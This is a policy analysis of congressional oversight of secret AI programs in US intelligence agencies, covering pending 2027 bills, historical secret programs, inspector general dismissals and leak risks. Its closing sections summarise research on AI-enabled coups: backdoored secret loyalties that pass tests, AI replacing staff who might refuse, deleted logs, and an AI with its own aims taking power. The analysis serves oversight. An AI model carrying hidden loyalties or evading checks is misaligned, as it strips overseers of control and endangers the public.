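Section 705 would not cover development as such. An agency could spend three years training a model without including it in these reports if it did not plan to use the model within a year. The section also would not stop an agency from using a model before reporting it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the reports as coming before deployment, but an agency that thought of a new use a week after one report could have it running well before the next. Section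 709 would set a stricter rule for exports, requiring a written risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed the export of advanced AI chips or American model weights.

The definition of a novel use has probably narrowed since the committee voted, because NSPM-11 replaced Biden's list of high-impact uses and its public text does not define any. Unless the new governance policy contains a definition, agencies could argue that no use counts as high-impact. The director would then report only uses that were missing from an agency's inventory or broke its restrictions. The inventories do not depend on either president's memorandum because they follow guidance required by an earlier intelligence act, but each agency compiles its own.

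If the bill became law in late December 2026, the director would have to submit one report in September 2028, before the presidential election, and the next in March 2029, within two months of the inauguration. A new director could start from the September report. The requirement would end on October 1, 2032, a month before the 2032 presidential election, so the administration that took office in January 2033 would not have to submit these reports unless Congress renewed it.

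### AI in lethal targeting

Section 702 concerns AI that helps the military decide whom or what to strike. The director of national intelligence would have 60 days to review the intelligence agencies' policies on it, 90 days to review every workflow that uses it, and 180 days to report to the intelligence committees. The report would list the AI tools and their tasks, and describe how much autonomy they have and whether a person must check their output before anyone circulates it. It would also cover whether users learn a tool's limits, such as the date its training data ends. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, would study how frontier models could cause targeting errors.

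The director would produce this report only once, so by January 2029 it would be about a year and a half old, and the agencies would probably have changed models since. It would cover the intelligence agencies but not the military commands that carry out strikes, though it would have to explain how the agencies and commands divide the work.

Section 706 might help a later investigator more. It would require a label on AI output used to develop intelligence for lethal targeting. The label would name the AI system, its task and an official who could answer questions. It would have to stay visible to everyone who later handled the data on the agencies' systems, so investigators of a strike like the one on the Iranian school could see where AI had contributed. The rule might not have covered the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo, because US forces were preparing to intercept the ship,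 not attack it.

Section 703 would create other useful records. Officials would have to track security incidents involving AI systems, and the director would have to consider rules for logging what AI agents do with the agencies' information. The section would not require anyone to send these records to Congress. Section 704, on a facility for testing AI security, would direct the NSA to use resources provided under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has revoked.

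### Whistleblowers, declassified facts and unusual access

An intelligence employee with an urgent complaint can take it directly to the intelligence committees, but only after giving a statement to the director of national intelligence or, at the CIA, to that agency's director. The employee must then follow the director's instructions for contacting the committees securely. A director can therefore block the complaint by never sending instructions. Under section 306, an employee who received no instructions within seven days could contact the committees without them.

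The committee's report says the seven-day deadline applies to inspectors general, but the bill applies it to the directors. Senator Ron Wyden also read the bill this way, and he welcomed the change although he voted against the bill. He objected that whistleblowers would still have to submit their complaints to a director who might retaliate. The committee rejected his amendment on whistleblowers by 9 votes to 8.

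Section 306 would cover secret development better than section 705, because an employee could complain about a program that agencies had never reported. But someone who knew about the program would have to be willing to risk complaining. Panetta learned of the unreported CIA program in 2009 only because officers told him.

Section 307 would require the director of national intelligence to notify both intelligence committees and the Archivist of the United States immediately when officials declassify facts about intelligence sources, methods or activities. The director would have to send them a copy of the information, which the Archivist would still have after an election. The Senate Intelligence Committee complained that it has historically not received timely notice of these declassifications. Agency heads who declassified something because the public interest outweighed the need for secrecy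 would also have to notify each chamber's main committee for government oversight. If officials published only the flattering test results of a secret model, committee members could compare them with whatever else they had read.

The bill would also end the requirement for Senate confirmation of the top lawyers at the CIA and the office of the director of national intelligence. Wyden called this especially troubling because these lawyers advise on secret and potentially controversial activities. New lawyers found the flaws in Bush's surveillance program, though White House officials, not senators, decided when those lawyers could see it. By contrast, the head of the Energy Department's intelligence office would need Senate confirmation starting January 21, 2029, the day after the next inauguration, and would serve for six years, longer than a presidential term.

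Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona was responsible for several of the AI provisions, including sections 702 and 705. He also wanted the director of national intelligence to report to Congress each year on temporary clearances and other exceptions that let people see classified intelligence without the usual background checks, according to his office's announcement, *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*. The report would count the exceptions by agency and level of access, group the reasons for them, and record whether each person still had access six months later. The first report would cover every year from 2017 to 2026, so the committees could compare both of Trump's terms with Biden's.

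Kelly's office describes this as part of the bill, but it appears in the committee's report as an instruction to the director. Such instructions are not law, but agencies usually follow them because the committee helps set their budgets. The information could matter for AI because companies and incoming officials may both need access quickly. In the same report, the committee favored faster clearances or one-time access to secret briefings for leading AI suppliers and researchers.

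The table compares the main duties.

| Duty | Who would receive the information | What it covers | When it ends | If officials do not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New uses of AI (section 705) | Intelligence committees | Uses considered for the next year | October 1, 2032 | No stated penalty |
| AI in lethal targeting (section 702) | Intelligence committees | Current use | After one report | No stated penalty |
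| Guidance for whistleblowers (section 306) | The employee | Complaints about development or use | No expiry | The employee can go to Congress without it |
| Declassification (section 307) | Intelligence committees, the Archivist, sometimes two oversight committees | Facts that officials declassify | No expiry | No stated penalty |
| Unusual access (Kelly) | Intelligence committees | People with access, not models | After five further yearly reports | No stated penalty |

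Only section 306 includes a remedy. The committee could have attached one to the AI reports, such as a spending ban like the 2024 one for controlled access programs. Elsewhere in S. 4615, it used a spending ban to keep the Homeland Security Department's intelligence office from moving into a building the department does not own.

### What the House bill adds

Representative Rick Crawford, who chairs the House committee, introduced its version on July 9 as H.R. 9624, according to wtfvote.us' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The committee approved it in a closed meeting on July 20. The bill would significantly increase funding for the agencies' use of frontier models, but the public text gives no figure.

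The House bill would establish by law a chief AI officer for all the intelligence agencies. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reports that Biden's director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, had appointed someone to this role, but that it was unclear whether anyone held it in July 2026. Section 703 of the Senate bill assigns several tasks to this officer. If negotiators kept those tasks but dropped the House's provision, they might be assigning work to a vacant position.

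The House bill would also give the inspector general for the intelligence agencies the law enforcement powers that inspectors general in cabinet departments have. The inspector general, Christopher Fox, argued in June that such powers could have exposed earlier intelligence abuses sooner and preserved evidence. The history only partly supports his argument. The power to make arrests would not have helped the NSA's inspector general while the White House was keeping Bush's surveillance program from him. Law enforcement powers might have mattered more after the CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes, when investigators needed to find out who was responsible. These powers would not stop a new president from dismissing an inspector general.

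### The David Rush case

The House Intelligence Committee also wants to prohibit the agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees, and cites the case of David Rush, who was a senior CIA official, as evidence for the ban. Investigators found more than $40 million in gold bars in his house, and people familiar with the case alleged that he had created a fake, highly classified program to obtain the money, according to The Washington Post's *CIA officer accused of stealing gold* (2026). Rush has since admitted inventing classified programs to divert nearly $200 million of government money, some of which paid for mansions in Florida, and agreed to forfeit $194 million, according to CBS News' *Ex-CIA official found with gold bars admits to sprawling scheme* (2026).

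Secrecy made the fraud easier because colleagues without access to a compartment could not expect to see what it produced. The House bill would make agency leaders give Congress a "full, complete, and accurate cost" for each program, project and activity. In the bill, the committee complains that agencies' budget documents leave out a significant amount of their funding, and that only one intelligence agency has passed a financial audit without reservations, although the law has required yearly audited accounts since 2014.

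This ban could reveal the development of an AI model earlier than section 705 would, since training costs money long before anyone uses the result. A committee with accurate figures for every project could ask why one had started buying so much computing power. But the figures would not show what the model could do. An agency could also misdescribe a program in a budget that looked honest, so someone outside the program would still have to check that the money had bought what the agency described. The committee's summary mentions no penalty for concealment.

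The House committee did use money to enforce another reporting duty. According to CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*, the committee adopted an amendment by Representative Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat, that would withhold part of the director of national intelligence's funding until Congress received overdue reports it had required on the 2024 and 2026 elections.

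### The objections on burden and secrecy

Officials could complain, as the White House did about Biden's rules, that the Senate's reports would slow agencies down. Staff who understand a new AI system would have to spend time describing it to Congress twice a year, including some uses the agency would later abandon. A list of everything the intelligence agencies hoped to do with AI in the coming year would also be valuable to a foreign spy.

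The Senate committee accepted part of the argument about the burden of reporting. Section 616 would repeal eighteen sets of reporting and briefing requirements that the committee calls "unnecessary, outdated, or duplicative". Most have little to do with AI, such as reports on software licenses, Chinese investment in minerals and foreign influence in universities. But one repeal would end a report on exemptions from cybersecurity rules for national security systems. Agencies run classified AI on those systems, and a new administration would want to know which of them were exempt.

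Section 705 addresses the objection about secrecy by keeping the reports classified and sending them only to the intelligence committees. It contains no waiver and does not let the director brief only the Gang of Eight. Kelly replies more broadly that "Congress has a responsibility to understand how it's being used" and to build in safeguards before problems arise. Crawford similarly argues for the House bill that the committee has a greater responsibility because the agencies work out of public view.

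The case for the reports is stronger than the case against them. The director would combine all the agencies' answers into one document, and an agency preparing to use a new model should already have written down its purpose, risks and tests. If it has not, the committees have good reason to know. The risk of a leak is real, but the committees already receive details of covert actions and secret budgets.

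Even with full reports, committee members may have no chance to debate a secret activity with their colleagues. Wyden was concerned about some intelligence activities and submitted two amendments about them to the bill's classified annex. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that they had missed the committee's deadline, and the majority upheld his ruling 9 to 8. Wyden had submitted them five days before the meeting. He said he could not remember the committee refusing to consider such an amendment in his more than 25 years as a member. He and Martin Heinrich voted against the bill partly for this reason.

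The Senate's AI reports would also not cover any Pentagon program outside the intelligence agencies. The intelligence committee acknowledged the general problem when it discussed space, saying that barriers between military and intelligence special access programs "impede oversight". The defense committees have supported one-time briefings for intelligence committee members on some military space programs. The intelligence committee plans to keep holding a yearly joint briefing with all the compartmented information available, but it did not call for a similar briefing on AI.

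### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Congress often adds the intelligence act to the annual defense authorization act, which tends to pass at the end of the year. The House passed the previous year's intelligence act this way on December 10, 2025, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford, Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025). Negotiators can drop provisions at this stage. The final text in 2025 left out the House's reforms to the use of publicly available intelligence.

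The deadline is firmer this time because this is the last intelligence authorization act of the 119th Congress, as Crawford noted in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford Opens Full Committee Markup on the FY27 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026). That Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires. The new committees would have to introduce the provisions again. They could reuse the text, but some of the members who negotiated it would have left.

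### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Three broader proposals in Congress would regulate frontier AI, but none had become law by December 4, 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

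These three proposals mainly concern private developers. The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into development, since evaluators inside a company could observe a model before its release. But an agency that trained a model for its own classified network would have no public release for a regulator to approve. None of the three would cover the agency unless the final law treated the government as a developer.

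The regulator could still learn about many of the models agencies use, because most start as commercial products. But it might examine a company's model before the Pentagon bought it and not learn what happened to the model afterward. A safety evaluation of the public version would not show how a model behaved after a change like the lower refusal rates in one version of OpenAI's contract. The Commerce Department's staff would need access to the classified version to test that.

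The power to block a model is a much stronger remedy than anything in section 705, but it would belong to the executive branch. A Commerce Department official who wanted to use it against the Pentagon or the CIA would need the president's support, and Congress would need separate reports to find out about such a dispute. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to begin. If Congress passed the act in the spring of 2027, officials would be putting those measures into effect in the autumn of 2028, just before the next presidential election.

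## What the cases share, where they differ and how far they fit AI

All five historical programs outlasted at least one head of government before anyone independent examined them thoroughly. The table's last column shows the number of years from each program's start to that examination, except for the toxins, where the count starts at Nixon's November 1969 order.

| Program | Briefed outside the program | Who told the successor | Record that survived | What brought fuller oversight | Years |
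|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Seven congressional leaders | Stimson and Groves, who had run it | Stimson's diary, Groves's official history | Use of the bomb, then the 1946 act | 4 |
| Chevaline | A few ministers, and the Cabinet in vague terms | Permanent civil servants | Cabinet papers, closed to ministers of the other party | The government's own announcement, then the Public Accounts Committee | 14 |
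| CIA toxins | Nobody, as far as is known | Nobody | A few files and the labelled cans | Repeated questions to CIA employees, then the Church Committee | 6 |
| NSA surveillance | Four to eight legislators, one judge at a time | Probably the officials who had run or used it | Presidential and court orders, inspectors general's reports | A newspaper story in 2005, then Snowden's leak in 2013 | 12 |
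| CIA interrogation | Leaders of the two intelligence committees | Bush had already acknowledged it publicly | CIA cables and emails, but not the videotapes | A press report on the destroyed tapes, then the Senate study | 7 |

The median is seven years, almost two presidential terms. Of the leaders who started these programs, only Bush had to defend his in public while still in office.

### When officials told outsiders

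Officials usually briefed outsiders when they needed something from them. Stimson went to congressional leaders in 1944 because the Army could no longer divert enough money. Cheney called eight congressional leaders to the White House in 2004 because the Justice Department would not certify the surveillance program. The Obama administration offered every legislator a paper on the collection of telephone records when the law authorizing it was about to expire. An AI program funded from an existing budget might need no new money, law or signature, so its managers would have no such reason to brief anyone.

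Colby and Panetta were the main exceptions. Each told Congress about a problem within weeks of learning of it, and neither had approved what he reported. Callaghan was a partial exception, since he left Thatcher his study of what should replace Polaris although nobody could have forced him to.

Successors mostly learned about a program from people with a stake in it. Some of the best criticism came from people who joined late and had no part in the original decision. Ronald Mason arrived at Chevaline ten years after the first studies, and Jack Goldsmith read the legal opinions on the surveillance program two years after John Yoo began writing them.

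These changes of personnel mattered more than changes of party. Four prime ministers from two parties continued Chevaline, and Obama kept the bulk collection of telephone records. Goldsmith, by contrast, worked for the president who had ordered the surveillance. Obama's ban on the CIA's interrogation methods is the clearest example of an election changing policy, though the agency had already stopped using them.

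The programs differ most in the records they left. Groves expected credit for the bomb and commissioned a history of it before it was finished. CIA officers who feared blame edited or destroyed some of their records. An AI program whose managers are proud of it will probably leave good files. But a new administration would most need the files of a program whose managers worried about its legality, and the CIA cases suggest that those files are the most likely to be thin. Six million pages of routine CIA messages still survived because officers in the field had to report to headquarters every day.

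### The programs nobody knows about

These five cases are public because their secrecy ended, which makes them a poor sample of secret programs. The median of seven years leaves out any program that is still hidden, and a few that had lasted decades would raise it. It also leaves out programs that a committee supervised well and closed without trouble, because nobody had a reason to leak or declassify their history. The five cases can't show how often secret programs escape oversight, but they are better evidence of how a particular safeguard breaks down.

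The sample also overrepresents programs that an event forced into the open. Groves and Stimson knew that the first bomb dropped on a city would end the secrecy. Analysts could use a secret AI model for years without causing any event that outsiders would connect with it.

### Which safeguards survived a change of people

The safeguards below are listed roughly in order of how well they preserved knowledge, and the power to use it, when personnel changed. The order is based on a few episodes, so the middle of the list is debatable.

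| Safeguard | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent committee staff | Senate staff continued the interrogation inquiry after Feinstein replaced Rockefeller as chair | The White House kept them out of the NSA briefings in 2003 |
| Career officials | CIA officers told Panetta in 2009 about a program Congress had never heard of | CIA scientists kept the toxin in 1970 |
| Courts | Judges made two departments keep their copies of the Senate report | The surveillance court relied for years on wrong descriptions of the telephone searches |
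| Inspectors general | A 2004 review led the CIA to suspend its interrogation techniques | The NSA's inspector general did not learn of the surveillance for ten months |
| Statutory reports | The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the joint committee informed through several elections | The Pentagon gave Congress wrong estimates for the A-12 aircraft in 1990 |
| Archives | The National Archives holds Obama's copy of the Senate report | Gottlieb's staff destroyed the CIA's drug files in 1973 |
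| Funding conditions | Representative Engel's pressure before a 1945 spending bill won him a tour of Oak Ridge | Bush vetoed a bill that tied money to briefings on the Syrian site |

Committee staff come first because they can keep an inquiry going and they work for people who can subpoena witnesses, publish findings and change the law. A change of majority need not remove them all. Since 2004, Senate rules have divided the Intelligence Committee's staff money 60 to 40 between the two parties, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rules also make the leaders of the Armed Services Committee nonvoting members. Critics say that so many committees share responsibility for intelligence that none has enough authority or expertise, while defenders say the overlap lets more people learn about secret work. The defenders have the better argument on continuity, because an election is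 unlikely to remove the experienced staff of several committees at once. But the executive branch decides whether staff may see a compartment, and in the worst cases it refused to let them.

Career officials usually know more than committee staff. They rank lower as overseers because they may have their own conduct to protect and can only pass a problem to someone else. Federal judges serve for life, and a court order binds the next administration as well as the present one. But a judge can act only when the government applies for something or somebody sues, and few people can sue over a program they don't know exists.

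Statutory reports rank low because a department can report only what its own managers know and are willing to write down, but committee staff would have little to work from without them. Funding conditions have the weakest record, although Congress has no stronger power than its control over spending. The automatic spending bars of 2022 and 2024 should work better than a condition in a yearly bill because they are already law and a president cannot veto them, but no public case has tested them yet.

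### The inspectors general dismissed in January 2025

Inspectors general would have ranked higher before January 2025. Congress created an independent one for the CIA in 1989, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, because it thought the agency had been unwilling to examine its own role in the secret arms sales to Iran. Formal access has generally improved since then. *DoD* (2017), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a Pentagon directive that grants the department's senior intelligence oversight official "complete and unrestricted access" to its intelligence work, including special access programs. But FAS could not tell from outside how well the system worked, and a right of access does little good if the official who holds it can be removed overnight.

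That happened to the inspectors general on January 24, 2025. The White House personnel office sent them a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. They had little chance to hand over unfinished work. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and Trump gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued, including Robert Storch of the Pentagon.

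Judge Ana Reyes ruled that September that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the fired watchdogs. She reasoned that if she did, Trump could give Congress the required notice and dismiss them again a month later, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). The White House had called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", and its lawyers argued that the limits on dismissal were unconstitutional.

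Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court decided whether Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026 the Court ruled 6 to 3 that he could, and that Congress may not require a president to have a reason for removing the commission's members. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) predicts that the decision will reach many other independent commissions. The decision does not settle the inspectors' case, because they never had that protection, only the right to notice. But the Court's broad view of presidential power strengthens the government's argument against the notice rule. The lawsuit was still open in July 2026, when Reyes told both sides to prepare for the next stage.

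The dismissals have coincided with less oversight. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) reports that 11 of 13 inspectors general in Cabinet departments were fired. By the end of May 2026, the average office had lost 19 percent of its staff since December 2024. In the six months to March 2026, these offices issued 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than their averages for 2020 to 2024. The three offices with the deepest staff cuts, at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, all above 50 percent. These figures don't measure the quality of the reports or separate out classified work. They also don't show how much of the decline came from the dismissals and how much from staff cuts across the government.

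For secret programs, who replaced the inspectors general may matter more than how many reports the replacements write. By September 2025 the Senate had confirmed Trump's nominee as inspector general of the CIA. In NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, eleven current and former staff members describe some new appointees at other agencies as promoting the president in ways that violate the independence the law requires. The State Department had no confirmed inspector general in August 2026. A president who can choose the inspectors and dismiss them without losing in court has considerable control over what they find. The public would probably notice a weak audit of the Education Department long before a weak audit of a waived special access program.

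Just Security has discussed moving inspectors general to the legislative branch. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General already works for Parliament. An American inspector who worked for Congress would be better protected from the president but easier to shut out of classified programs, since presidents already claim the right to decide which secrets Congress may see.

Career officials may also become easier to dismiss. The administration has argued that the constitution lets it override career prosecutors' job protections, according to *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026), an opinion on the firing of the prosecutor Maurene Comey. In March 2026 the board that hears federal employees' appeals accepted that the attorney general has unrestricted power to fire immigration judges and other "inferior officers", a legal term for officials below the top level. A full federal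 appeals court agreed in June to review that decision (*Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). If the government wins such cases and the reasoning spreads, the second safeguard in the table would weaken in the same way as the fourth.

### Whether wider briefings leak

Officials defend narrow briefings mainly by arguing that wider ones leak. Leaks are common. Agencies reported 37 suspected criminal leaks of classified information to the Justice Department in 2016, according to FAS's *37 Leak Cases Were Reported to Dept of Justice in 2016* (2017), close to the average of 39.7 a year from 2009 to 2015. FAS concluded that some leaking continues however hard officials try to stop it.

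Such counts are weak evidence of who leaked. The CIA makes many of the leak reports, but a former official told The Intercept (2021) that other agencies base their own intelligence reports on CIA material, so a leak from one of them can look like the CIA's. According to FAS's *DoD Inspector General Tallies Leaks of Classified Intel* (2012), a review by the Pentagon's inspector general did attribute some disclosures of compartmented intelligence between December 2008 and December 2011 directly to a senior Defense Department official, whom the published version does not name.

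Senior officials have also tolerated leaks in practice. Sagar (2013), replying to the legal scholar David Pozen, starts from Pozen's observation that the executive branch has never made punishing leakers a priority and that the rate of indictments is close to zero. Pozen argues that powerful officials tolerate leaks partly because they find them useful. If he is right, officials who warn that a committee will leak are holding it to a stricter standard than the executive branch applies to itself.

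In the five historical cases, the people known to have given away secrets worked inside the programs: Klaus Fuchs at the bomb laboratory and Edward Snowden at the NSA. Nobody has shown that a briefed legislator exposed any of the five programs, but this is weak evidence that legislators keep secrets, because so few of them knew anything they could have leaked. A better test is how much briefing more legislators would have added to the risk. By June 2002, more than 500 people knew about the NSA's surveillance, about six of them in Congress. Briefing every member of both intelligence committees would have added a few dozen people.

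Legislators pose a special risk because the Constitution protects what they say in debate. A senator could reveal a program on the Senate floor without fear of prosecution. Ron Wyden had as strong a motive as anyone to do so, but for two years he hinted at the telephone program without describing it. The evidence supports limiting operational details to a short list of people, but it is a poor reason to exclude whole intelligence committees and their cleared staff. The argument for excluding them is even weaker for AI, because members can judge a model from its purpose, cost and test results without having a copy of the weights, which are what a foreign spy would most want.

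### Companies, copies and speed

The NSA's surveillance resembles a secret AI program more closely than the other cases do. It ran on computers in existing buildings, relied on private companies, and became so complicated that no single person fully understood it. But AI differs from it in ways that matter when governments change.

With AI, private companies hold much more of the knowledge than they did in the NSA case. The telephone companies supplied records, but NSA staff wrote the searches. With a commercial model, the supplier's engineers have much of the expertise. They can preserve knowledge that the government loses and pass it on if the agency lets them talk to the new officials.

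A company can also force a question into the open. In 2006 one telephone company's wish for a court order helped bring the bulk collection of telephone records before a judge. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms had a similar effect twenty years later, with worse consequences for the company. Ahmadi (2026) reports in *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic* that Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company that August and wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check" for punishing critics. The ruling makes it a little safer for a supplier to object, but a supplier forbidden to describe the use it objected to would still have trouble explaining itself to the public.

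Copying also makes it harder to establish who controls a model. Truman could take charge of the atomic bombs in August 1945 because the Army had very few, and Groves knew where each one was. A new president might find that several agencies and their suppliers each held a version of the same model, and that some had altered theirs for uses the others did not know about.

AI also changes faster than yearly reports can follow. A report sent to Congress on March 1, 2026, could have correctly described Claude as the frontier model on the military's classified systems. By September most of that work had moved to other models, so a new committee chair who read the report in January 2027 would learn about tools that had mostly been replaced. Chevaline, by contrast, took so long that a minister could return to office after several years and find the same project.

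This speed may help a new government because past spending, which was an argument for continuing Chevaline, is a weaker argument for keeping a secret model if a newer commercial one performs better. The training data and methods keep their value longer, though, and managers could use them to defend the program after the model was out of date.

### Staff who might have objected

Secret programs have always needed people, and some of those people have objected. Comey, Mueller and Goldsmith made Bush change the surveillance program by preparing to resign. Panetta learned what the CIA had kept from Congress because CIA officers told him. If AI did most of the work, fewer people would be in a position to threaten to resign or to tell a new director what had been withheld.

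In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the extreme form of this danger. Leaders seizing power illegally have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their refusal has been one of the main protections against a coup. They argue that sufficiently capable AI could remove this protection in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to themselves. Developers could give a system a secret loyalty that passed security tests and took effect after a government had deployed it. A small group could keep the strongest capabilities, such as hacking and strategic planning, for its own use. Davidson, of the Forethought Institute, discusses the paper at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

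Oversight can suffer without anyone planning a coup. Suppose each person in a secret program independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting serious wrongdoing to an outsider. The chance that at least one person speaks up is about 95 percent in a program of 3,000, roughly the number cleared for the NSA's surveillance by 2007, but only about 3 percent in a program of 30. These figures are only illustrative, because real people influence one another and many know too little to recognize wrongdoing. Still, a program that automates most of its jobs to save money could lose its potential whistleblowers by accident. Hadshar has since put more weight on gradual changes of this kind, which she thinks could be as dangerous as a deliberate grab for power.

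The history gives some support to a less worried view. Human staff were an unreliable check. Most of those who knew about the NSA's surveillance kept silent, and the CIA scientists who disobeyed Nixon did so to keep a poison. An AI system that reliably followed orders would have destroyed it. AI systems can also log everything they do, whereas CIA officers shortened or skipped the records of their briefings. Developers can train a model to refuse illegal orders, and every copy of it would then refuse them.

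These replies depend on who controls the model, because whoever runs it may be able to delete its logs or train away its refusals. The "minimal refusal rates" in a disputed version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract might suit ordinary military work, where a refusal can be a nuisance, but a model that rarely refuses would also be less likely to object to an unlawful order.

There is also disagreement about what a successful AI-enabled coup would mean for the danger of AI itself taking power. It would at least show that the AI had obeyed its operators. But if the plotters had removed the people able to check their AI systems, they would be trusting those systems completely, and a model with its own aims could then take power more easily.

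Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers and that outsiders test systems for hidden loyalties. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies partly meet the first recommendation, but only if commanders use different models to check one another. The second requires inspectors whom the program's managers cannot dismiss or keep out.
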